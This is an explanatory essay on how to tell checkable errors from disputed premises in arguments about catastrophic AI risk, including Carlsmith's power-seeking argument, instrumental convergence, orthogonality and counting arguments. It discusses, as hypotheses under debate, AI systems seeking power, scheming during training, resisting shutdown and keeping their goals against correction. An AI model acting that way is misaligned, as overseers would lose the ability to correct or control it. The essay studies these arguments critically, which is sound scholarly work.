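# Checkable flaws and disputed premises in arguments about catastrophic AI risk

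## What separates a checkable flaw from a disputed premise?

Since at least the late 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their arguments have several steps, mix observation with prediction, and draw objections at almost every point. Some objections allege an error that any competent person can confirm by checking, such as a step that does not follow, a wrong sum, or a citation that does not match its source. Others reject an assumption about future machines, minds, or what is worth wanting, which nobody can settle today by checking. The difference has mattered in practice since organisations began offering money for good criticism, because a sponsor has to decide whether the critic was right before paying.

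One exchange over *AI 2027*, a scenario and forecast that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included both kinds of objection. The forecast estimated when a leading company would have an AI that could do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Two months later, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a pseudonymous computational physicist (titotal, 2025), raised a long list of objections. One was that the model gave absurd past values for the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters traced this to a faulty interpolation in their code and accepted the correction. Another was that they gave too much weight to faster-than-exponential progress, in which each doubling of the length of task that an AI can finish takes less time than the last. The forecasters rejected this objection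 and replied that, if anything, they should have given such progress more weight.

The interpolation could be checked by comparing what the code did with what its authors had meant it to do. The only evidence about the growth curve was a few noisy measurements, which both sides agreed many different lines could fit, and arguments about what very capable systems would be like.

### The parts of an argument

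In logic, an objection to an argument can target a premise or an inference. A premise is a statement that the argument assumes without proving, such as "the shop closes at six" in an argument that it is too late to buy milk. An inference is the step from premises to a conclusion, such as concluding that the shop is shut because it closes at six and it is now seven.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. "All fish can sing; a trout is a fish; so a trout can sing" is valid even though its first premise is false. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, like "every month has at least 28 days; February is a month; so February has at least 28 days." An unstated premise is an assumption that an argument needs but does not include. For example, "The road is wet, so it has rained" depends on the assumption that only rain wets roads.

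A checkable flaw is an invalid step, a miscalculation or a misread source that a competent third party can confirm with a known amount of effort. A disputed premise is one that informed people disagree about and that no available check can settle.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument from power-seeking holds that capable AI agents with the wrong goals would seek power and so disempower humanity. Most writers have made the case in flowing prose, which leaves a critic to guess what the premises are. Joseph Carlsmith, working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, numbered them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that all of the following could come true by 2070, each premise assuming the ones before it:

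1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible price, AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and their models of the world represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would lead to.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
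3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with high impact: say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
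6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

Anyone who accepts all six premises has to accept the conclusion. The last two are enough on their own: if AI systems permanently disempower humanity, and if that is an existential catastrophe, then an existential catastrophe has happened. The first four describe the steps leading to disempowerment and let a reader assign a probability to each. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an even simpler argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, that they will destroy humanity if they do, and that they will therefore destroy humanity. The inference is valid, so a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

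So checking the six-line version for invalid steps will turn up few, and it is more useful to examine the reasons people give for each line. Carlsmith points out one exception, which is that a key term may shift between a weak and a strong meaning. A reader might accept that companies will want AI that "plans" in some loose sense, then start thinking of the relentless sort of planning that would lead to power-seeking. If the premises use the word in both senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

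### Six objections, four classes

The four classes of objection are invalid step, miscalculation, misread source and disputed premise. An objection's class depends on what it alleges, so an objection can be wrong and still belong to its class.

| Objection to the argument from power-seeking | Class | What a judge would look at |
|---|---|---|
| That power would help an AI agent reach its goals does not show that the agent would go after it. | Invalid step | Whether the first claim can be true and the second false |
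| Carlsmith's six probabilities do not multiply to 5%. | Miscalculation | The multiplication |
| The theorem that supporters cite does not prove that AI agents would take resources from people. | Misread source | The text of the theorem |
| People would contain the damage long before it reached all of humanity. | Disputed premise | Nothing decisive yet |
| A future outside human control need not be a bad one. | Disputed premise | Nothing that anyone could observe |
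| Cutting an argument into many stages drags the final probability down. | Hard to place | Depends on which part of the objection is at issue |

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an inference from instrumental convergence is invalid. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as power and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. In a well-known statement from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred directly from this claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad gives a counterexample in which the premise holds and the conclusion fails. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

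Thorstad's example shows that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. It doesn't show that an AI agent would have scruples of that kind, and a defender can repair the argument by adding the assumption that the agents in question will care too little about anything that power-seeking would damage. The argument is then valid, and the remaining dispute is about whether developers will build such agents. An objection can thus go from identifying a checkable flaw to disputing a premise without anybody changing their mind. The critic's target also matters. Bostrom wrote that the claim about usefulness implies the claim about pursuit, which leaves that inference open to the objection. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim about what to expect by default, and grants that one can imagine a system with bad objectives that never considers plans for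 gaining power. Against Carlsmith's version, Thorstad's example is evidence about a premise but not a refutation.

Bostrom's argument may have other gaps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, for instance whether raising the probability of success is enough. Finding such an unstated premise reveals a real gap in the argument, but does not by itself show that the premise is false.

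The arithmetic objection in the table is easy to check with a calculator. The six figures multiply to 5.1%, so the objection fails. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) describes a harder arithmetic case. The company Good Judgment had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the six premises. Their median answers for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median answer for all six together was 1%, five times as high.

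The median total can differ from the product of the median premise estimates even when no one has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two premises. Ann gives them 20% and 90%, Ben 20% and 20%, and Cleo 90% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. But Ann's own total is 18%, Ben's is 4% and Cleo's is 18%, so the median total is 18%. All three multiplied correctly, yet the product of the medians matches only Ben's total.

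Other objections about numbers need an agreed standard before anyone can rule on them. Part of titotal's case against the AI 2027 model was that it fitted past data poorly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes many of the disagreements in that exchange to different views on how closely such calculations should match the past. A judge can measure the size of a misfit, but the two sides must first agree on how large a misfit is too large, or the judge will end up deciding that for them.

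A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is a fair example of a source that gets misread. They studied idealised agents in a mathematical model and proved, roughly, that actions that keep more outcomes reachable are optimal at least as often as actions that keep fewer, across the possible ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes. Since shutdown closes off nearly every outcome, most such agents would do better to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, that these agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Anyone who cites the paper as proof of that conjecture has misread it, and a judge can confirm this by reading one paragraph. Carlsmith does not make this mistake, since he refers to the paper only as a formal version of a similar argument.

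Critics also misread arguments, as when one online detractor mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. The 80% applies to the second premise, which makes a narrower claim about strong incentives to build systems with all three of the listed properties.

Whether people would contain the damage is a disputed premise. Carlsmith and the superforecasters considered the same report, but the panel thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three far less likely. They differed especially widely on whether trillion-dollar failures would grow into the disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith read the panel's written reasons and reported that they had not changed his estimate much. Neither side had made an error that the other could point to. They weighed the same considerations differently, and the events that would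 show who weighed them better haven't happened yet.

The last premise does not even depend on future events. Thorstad lists several reasons a philosopher might deny it: failing to create future people harms no one, our descendants might mostly suffer, or whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith agrees that the premise is largely a matter of philosophy or ethics, and gives this as an extra reason not to defer to forecasters on it.

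The remaining complaint is about stages, and its proponents call it the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares raised it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he gave an estimate of about 77%, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%. Soares does not dispute the multiplication, although the complaint sounds like a charge of miscalculation. It contains at least two separate claims.

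One claim is about logic. Multiplying the premises gives the probability that all six hold, but catastrophe could still happen if one of them fails, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so. A judge could confirm this in minutes, and Carlsmith concedes it, describing the product as a lower bound and adding a percentage point or two to compensate. The other claim is about psychology. It says that people fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true and are reluctant to assign 98% to any premise, so every extra stage lowers the total. Carlsmith tested this by recasting the argument with three premises and still got about 5%, but this is weak evidence because Carlsmith had spent so long with the six-premise version. A better experiment would give one group the six premises and another only the conclusion. Even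 a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show which answer was more accurate, since a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. The fallacy also can't fully explain the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's, because Soares's 77% was itself a product of three stages. Soares took a difference of that size to mean that the two of them disagreed about the world.

### Three senses of "unverifiable"

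People often dismiss claims about future AI as "unverifiable", a word that covers three different situations. Someone who pays for criticism needs to know which one applies.

A claim is uncheckable in the strictest sense if nobody can check it even in principle. The moral part of the sixth premise is like this, because people could watch the whole future unfold and still disagree about whether it was a good one. Vague claims can seem uncheckable too, but more precise wording can fix them. Carlsmith admits that the premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, where people bet on events and somebody has to declare the winner. The second premise gives no figure for how strong an incentive must be, so one reader may have $1 billion a year in mind and another $50 billion. The fourth premise is more precise because it sets a threshold of $1 trillion. Carlsmith warns, however, that very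 exact wording can exclude scenarios that belong in the argument.

In another sense, nobody can check the claim yet. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Some evidence will come sooner. Each new AI model adds a measurement to the curve that titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters disagreed about, and because instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, the behaviour of increasingly capable agents bears on it long before 2070. The fifth premise is harder to check, because people could recognise that it was false, but nobody would be in a position to confirm that it was true.

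Finally, a check may be possible today but not worth the time or money. The AI 2027 model had only about 300 lines of code, as titotal noted, and a physicist with modelling experience could analyse it in their spare time. Even so, the job kept growing, because titotal found more problems each time it seemed finished. Carlsmith's report has more than 180 footnotes, many of them citing several works. A patient reader could compare every one with its source, but most of them could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Suppose the full comparison would cost $2,000 and had a 5% chance of finding an error that mattered. It would be worth paying for only if correcting such an error were worth more than $40,000.

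A sponsor has to act differently in each situation. If nobody can check a claim even in principle, a judge can only give an opinion, so a prize for refuting the claim would in effect reward persuading the judge. If nobody can check it yet, the sponsor can hold the money until a stated date or name an earlier observation it will accept instead. If checking is too expensive, the sponsor can pay more or ask critics to submit something quick to confirm. Thorstad's bank robbery example takes a minute to read. A bug report that includes the faulty line and a corrected run takes perhaps an hour to test, even if the critic spent many evenings finding the bug.

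## How can it be shown that a step in an argument does not follow?

The most direct way to show that a step does not follow is to describe a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One is enough, even if it is unrealistic, because the conclusion of a valid argument must be true in every possible case where the premises are. Take the argument "Every key on this ring opens a door, so there is a door that every key on this ring opens." Suppose the ring has two keys, one that opens only the shed and one that opens only the cellar. Each key opens a door, but no door is opened by both, so the conclusion does not follow. A judge can see this without knowing anything about any real keys.

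*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents would resist shutdown, argues that even if staying switched on helps with some goal, it does not follow that it helps with an agent's goals taken together. A household robot might have the goal of fetching coffee and the far higher-priority goal of stopping when its owner presses the off switch. Ignoring the switch would let the robot fetch the coffee but defeat its more important goal.

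Words like "likely" make counterexamples harder to use. One Swede who can't swim doesn't refute the argument "Most Swedes can swim, and Ada is a Swede, so Ada can probably swim." Similarly, Bostrom claimed in his account of instrumental convergence that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, so one philosopher, Thorstad, who would not rob a bank doesn't quite refute it. The counterexample has to be a whole population of agents with scruples like his, all of whom would find power useful and few of whom would seize it, but such a population is no harder to imagine than one such agent.

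If everyone agrees that an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false, a critic needs nothing more to show that it is invalid, whatever its structure. Critics can't use this method on arguments about a future catastrophe, because nobody can yet observe whether the conclusion is false. They have to invent a case where the premises would be true and the conclusion false, or build an argument with the same structure and true premises on a subject where people already know the conclusion is false.

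### Massey's asymmetry

In "The Fallacy Behind Fallacies" (1981), the philosopher Gerald Massey argued that matching an argument to a known bad pattern, a seemingly quicker method offered by logic textbooks, does not prove the argument invalid. One such pattern is affirming the consequent: "If it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing." García Duque (2011) explains that Massey gave a valid argument that fits this pattern.

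Another example is the argument "If the shop is open, then it is open and heated. It is open and heated. So it is open." This has the same pattern as the argument about snow (if P, then Q; Q; so P), yet its conclusion must be true if the second premise is.

A logician can prove by form that an argument is valid, but not that it is invalid. An argument has many forms at once, depending on how much of its detail the logician keeps, and it is valid if any one of them is valid. A valid argument can also have an invalid form. For example, every argument with a single premise, including every valid one, fits the invalid form "P, so Q". To prove an argument invalid by its form, a critic would have to show that it has no valid form at all, even in systems of logic that nobody has worked out yet.

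Replacing each sentence in an argument with a letter can make a valid argument look invalid. "Ana is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal, so Ana is taller than Cal" looks invalid in this form, but no one can describe a situation in which it fails, because of what "taller" means. Describing a counterexample avoids this problem because the case must fit the meaning of the argument's own words, not just a pattern extracted from them. A defender can still reply that the case is impossible.

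Finocchiaro disputes the asymmetry in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*. He holds that a critic can justify a verdict of valid or invalid to a greater or lesser degree, and that neither justification is itself formally valid. Someone who shows that a prose argument is valid must first claim that a certain formula captures the prose, and logic cannot prove that claim. Botting, in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, grants that "this has an invalid form, so it is invalid" is not a valid inference, but thinks it can still be a good argument. That seems right in practice. Once a critic has matched an argument to a bad pattern, it is reasonable to ask the defender to point out the valid form the critic missed or supply the missing premise.

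### Adding the missing premise

Supplying a premise is too easy, because any argument becomes valid if we add "if these premises hold, so does the conclusion". For example, "The moon is bright tonight, so bread will cost more tomorrow" is invalid, but adding the premise "If the moon is bright tonight, bread will cost more tomorrow" makes it valid. The dispute then moves to the added premise, as in Thorstad's bank robbery example.

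Defenders of an argument can sometimes fix a step that does not follow by adding an unstated premise. If this were never allowed, almost every argument in prose would be invalid, because people leave out what they take to be obvious. But no such argument would be invalid if it were always allowed. So a judge needs some way to tell whether an added premise is a fair repair or a concession that the original step did not follow.

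Repairing an argument by adding a premise is fair if the author was plainly relying on that premise, perhaps because it appears elsewhere in the same work, and if someone could have grounds for believing it without already believing the conclusion. A premise that says only "if the other premises hold, so does the conclusion" does not meet the second condition, because the only grounds for believing it are the ones the critic has just found inadequate. Anyone who makes a repair concedes the objection if the author claimed to reach the conclusion without the new premise. They also concede something if the repaired argument covers fewer cases than the original was meant to.

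Thorstad points out a gap in the argument from power-seeking. Even if many agents would pursue power, it does not follow that they would pursue it far enough to disempower everyone. Most people want a salary, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Defenders fill the gap by adding two premises, that developers will deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would go that far. The dispute can then shift to whether those premises are true.

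The repaired argument is valid only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both added premises. On common definitions, an AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It is easy to believe that developers will deploy agents that are misaligned in this sense, but hard to believe that those agents would take over the world. If "misaligned" instead describes agents that care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, the second added premise becomes more plausible. The repair is fair, but it does not settle the dispute over whether developers will build such agents.

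### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, allege a shift of meaning in a simpler and better-known argument, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

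Philosophers call the second premise the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, however, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, which is skill at finding means to whatever goal one has. If the premises are about different things, the conclusion does not follow from them.

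Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both places. When they use the general meaning in both, they doubt the second premise, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and an intellect that surpasses people at nearly everything should be able to do so too. For example, someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life.

If "intelligence" has its instrumental meaning throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and they endanger nobody, because they take no account of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could work that out would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at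 Go. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the instrumental meaning is enough for both premises. He argues that the system can think that other things matter more, but that this gives it no reason to change course. Suppose that an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, and switching would nearly always produce fewer. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal, and promises a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI then switches, but it does so for the sake of the paperclips,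 so it is still reasoning about means.

Häggström admits that the reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the critics doubt. The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true together but does not give the combination a probability of zero. Even if they were all true, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive.

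Müller and Cannon also asked for criticism on the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample to the claim that broad intelligence makes narrow goals unstable. AIXI-tl is a mathematically defined agent that needs far too much computation to build, but it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. Another commenter answered that AIXI does not reason about its goals, so it cannot show what happens to an agent that does. They agreed about how AIXI works but disagreed about whether it was a relevant example.

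The equivocation charge rests on a disputed premise. A judge can confirm from Bostrom's text that the two definitions differ, but the difference ruins the argument only if no single meaning makes both premises acceptable. That depends on whether very capable agents would give up their final goals for moral reasons. A smaller correction from the forum is easier to accept. A commenter noted that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it *would*. The reply from the paper's side was that "would" was intended, and that the argument perhaps does not need so strong a claim.

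### Counting the possible goals

Another well-known argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith observed in a report that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to earn high reward without scheming. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

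Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network that has learned a real pattern must behave in a specific way on examples it has never seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples (overfitting) can do anything on new ones. More possible networks therefore overfit than learn the pattern, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

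Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. Researchers trained it on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. The number of ways to assign answers to all the pairs while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and in nearly all of those assignments most of the other answers are wrong. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training rarely leads to such networks.

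Davies (2012), in *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?*, calls this method "refutation by analogy" and considers it insecure. Massey's point explains why, since the original argument may share the parody's bad form but have some further feature that makes its conclusion follow. The parody does prove that "there are more of these" is not enough by itself to justify "expect one of these".

Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle that *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies to the debate, illustrates the same point without neural networks. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draws a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The question is how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

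- If you pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3, because the second has to land on the third of the rim farthest from the first.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to fall in the inner half of the radius.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

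The methods give different answers because each counts a different set of possibilities and treats everything in that set as equally likely. Counting goals, behaviours or settings of a network's internal numbers can give different answers for the same reason.

Defenders of the argument replied that nobody should give every possibility equal weight. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated ones, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks will learn real patterns. The defenders say this is no reassurance about goals, because the simplest goals are not the ones people want an AI to have. A sceptic in the same discussion asked what the counting still added if simplicity decides the weights. Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" is ambiguous. They add that what researchers know about training is evidence against scheming, for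 instance because networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

The argument is now about how training works, and experiments bear on it. In one by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. The agent had picked up the wrong goal, as the pessimists would expect. But putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new examples.

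Inferring a probability from a raw count is a proved flaw, but if the count is weighted by what training favours, the dispute is over the weights. Belrose and Pope's title claims more than they prove, since a rough count might still be slight evidence for someone who knew nothing else. *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts this, but compares the argument to reasoning that evolution is unlikely to produce legs because, of all the sets of DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution produces legs all the time. What matters is how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AI systems that leave people alive, and according to the paper, nobody really knows.

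### Giving up a goal

Keeping one's goals is one of the means that instrumental convergence is supposed to cover. An agent that wants paperclips will make more of them if it keeps wanting them, so a rational agent should resist any change to its goals. This matters for safety because people might want to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals, because it only requires the agent to take the means to goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the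 first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. The example raises the question of exactly when she was irrational.

The critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she would not get one unless she kept that goal. The paper anticipates this objection and replies that by the time the wall goes unpainted, she is no longer failing to achieve any goal of hers. The critic thinks this reply misses the point, because an agent is irrational about means when she does not take a means necessary to her goal, whether or not she later cares about the result.

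Another way to locate the disagreement is to ask how an agent scores its future. Suppose an AI makes 10 paperclips a day, and tonight it could switch its goal to baking cakes and bake 10 tomorrow. If it scores both days by the goal it has now, keeping the goal gives 20 and switching gives 10. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options give 20, and it has no reason to prefer either. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world on day t, V<sub>t</sub> what the agent values on that day, and V<sub>0</sub> what it values now. An agent that scores the first way maximises the sum of V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) over the days t, and one that scores the second way maximises the sum of V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>).

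Several commenters thought the first rule was part of what it means to have a goal. One added that an agent of the second kind would want to switch at once to whatever goal was easiest to achieve. Southan denied that the paper assumes the second rule, and stressed that it claims only that changing goals would not be irrational, not that AI systems will do so.

Philosophers disagree about the underlying question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view, on which someone who has a goal but does not intend the necessary means can resolve the conflict by intending the means, dropping the goal, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. This view fits the timing objection because it counts dropping a goal as one way of being rational. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, by contrast, uses decision theory to show that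 instrumental rationality is biased towards preserving an agent's desires, even if those desires are chosen at random.

The timing objection therefore also ends in a disputed premise, this one about what rationality requires. A defender could avoid the dispute by adding the premise that advanced AI systems will judge plans by their present goals. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for some such reason. But he points out that the thesis would then hold only for systems built in a certain way, whereas Bostrom and others wanted it to hold for any likely superintelligence, however alien. Someone worried about the systems that companies are likely to build may readily accept that limit.

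### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of an argument written in a formal language follows by fixed rules. Related programs search for proofs, or for small imaginary worlds in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Finding such a world proves that the conclusion does not follow from the formalized premises. Massey's difficulty does not arise, because writing the argument as formulas fixes its form.

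Programs can also find contradictions among premises. People easily miss these because anything follows from a contradiction, so every step looks valid. The logician Kurt Gödel's notes from 1970 contain a formal proof that God exists. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave Gödel's original axioms to automatic theorem provers, and one found that the axioms were inconsistent.

The problem came from Gödel's definition of an essence. In his notes, a property is an essence of a thing if it entails every property the thing has. He left out the condition that the thing must itself have the essence. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, entails every property, so by this definition it is an essence of everything. Gödel also defined a thing as existing necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something, and the axioms imply that such a thing could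 exist. If it did, something would have to be different from itself.

The logician Dana Scott's version of the proof includes the missing condition, and the programs found that version consistent. The repair is fair, since any ordinary notion of an essence includes the condition. The repair does not make the remaining axioms true, but a judge could confirm the original flaw without holding any view about God.

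Mathematicians now use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to certify AI-written proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. Because the computer checks the proof, people only have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are usually short. In the arguments about AI risk, by contrast, the proof may be three lines long, and the difficulty is in judging whether the formal statement means what the author meant.

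Müller and Cannon's charge is a good example. Consider this argument about systems that people might build: every superintelligent system is beyond human control; some superintelligent system has a goal that would destroy humanity; so some system beyond human control has such a goal. Translating this into a formal language requires deciding whether "superintelligent" is the same term in both premises or two different terms.

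| Translation | What the checker reports | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| One term for "superintelligent" | Valid | Whether any single meaning makes both premises true |
| Two terms, one general and one instrumental | Invalid; in the counterexample, the only system with a destructive goal is a brilliant Go program that its owner can unplug | Whether the author really used two meanings |
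| Two terms, plus "whatever is superintelligent in the instrumental sense is so in the general sense" | Valid | Whether the added premise is true |

All three reports are correct, and the critic and the defender could each submit the translation that suits them. A checker would still be useful because they would have to write down the choice they disagree about.

Recent attempts to formalise the ordinary-language case have mostly faced the same choices about how to define its terms. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) formalises by hand the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Tarsney models an agent as moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of at least three final outcomes. The agent always maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. Roughly, a means is convergent if an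 agent with randomly generated goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney gives three formal definitions of convergence, which differ in strength, and several of "power".

Power counts as convergent to different degrees under these definitions. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent means can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that power is convergent is often not enough to predict what an agent will do. It is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

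Tarsney takes "randomly generated" to mean, among other things, that swapping the values of any two outcomes leaves a set of goals exactly as likely as before. This is a reasonable way to represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. But Belrose and Pope's objection applies again when someone uses the theorem to predict what a trained system will do, because training does not treat all outcomes alike when it shapes a system's goals. Verifying every line of Tarsney's proof would not show whether the assumption fits trained systems.

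## How can it be shown that a cited source does not say what is claimed?

A correct proof does not support an argument that needs a different result. To show that someone has misread a source, a critic compares the sentence that cites it with the passage it relies on and points out where they differ. Often the citing sentence leaves out a condition. Suppose a guidebook says that a mountain road is open from June to October, and a friend cites it as saying that the road is open. Anyone with a copy can confirm the misreading without driving up the mountain. But they can't tell from the guidebook alone whether the road is open today, because that depends on the date.

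### Do theorems show that capable agents maximise expected utility?

Several arguments about AI risk assume that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, acting as if they had scored every outcome and were aiming for the highest average score. Writers who assume this often add that these agents will seek resources and resist shutdown.

They defend the assumption by arguing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. For example, someone who swaps a bicycle for a scooter, and then swaps the scooter for the same bicycle with a flat tyre, would have done better to keep the bicycle. An advanced AI would presumably avoid that kind of waste. Many writers have said that mathematical results they call coherence theorems prove the link between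 avoiding such waste and maximising expected utility.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the theorems that people had cited and found that none of them states this. The best known is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences among lotteries, each of which gives every outcome some probability. It proves that an agent's preferences fit the pattern of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms:

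- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

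Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem. It implies that an agent that breaks one of the axioms does not maximise expected utility, but not that the agent will ever waste anything.

The complete class theorem comes closer to what is claimed. A policy specifies what an agent will do after each thing it might observe, and one policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, an agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a chance above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Other commonly cited results, such as Cox's theorem, restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

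### Why completeness matters

Completeness needs defending, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. Suppose Nadia has won a week in Rome with free breakfasts, which she would rather have than not. She has no preference between that week and a week of hiking in Norway, and she would still have none without the breakfasts.

Nadia is not indifferent between the trips. If she were indifferent between Norway and Rome with breakfasts, taking away the breakfasts would make her prefer Norway, but it doesn't. Thornley calls what she has a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out. No set of scores can represent her preferences. If Rome scores 10 without breakfasts and 11 with them, Norway cannot equal both, so the scores would imply at least one preference she doesn't have.

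Now suppose someone offers to swap her prize for the Norway trip, and then to swap the Norway trip for Rome without breakfasts. She has no objection to either swap, but if she accepts both, she has lost her breakfasts for nothing. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, and they have used money pumps to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences.

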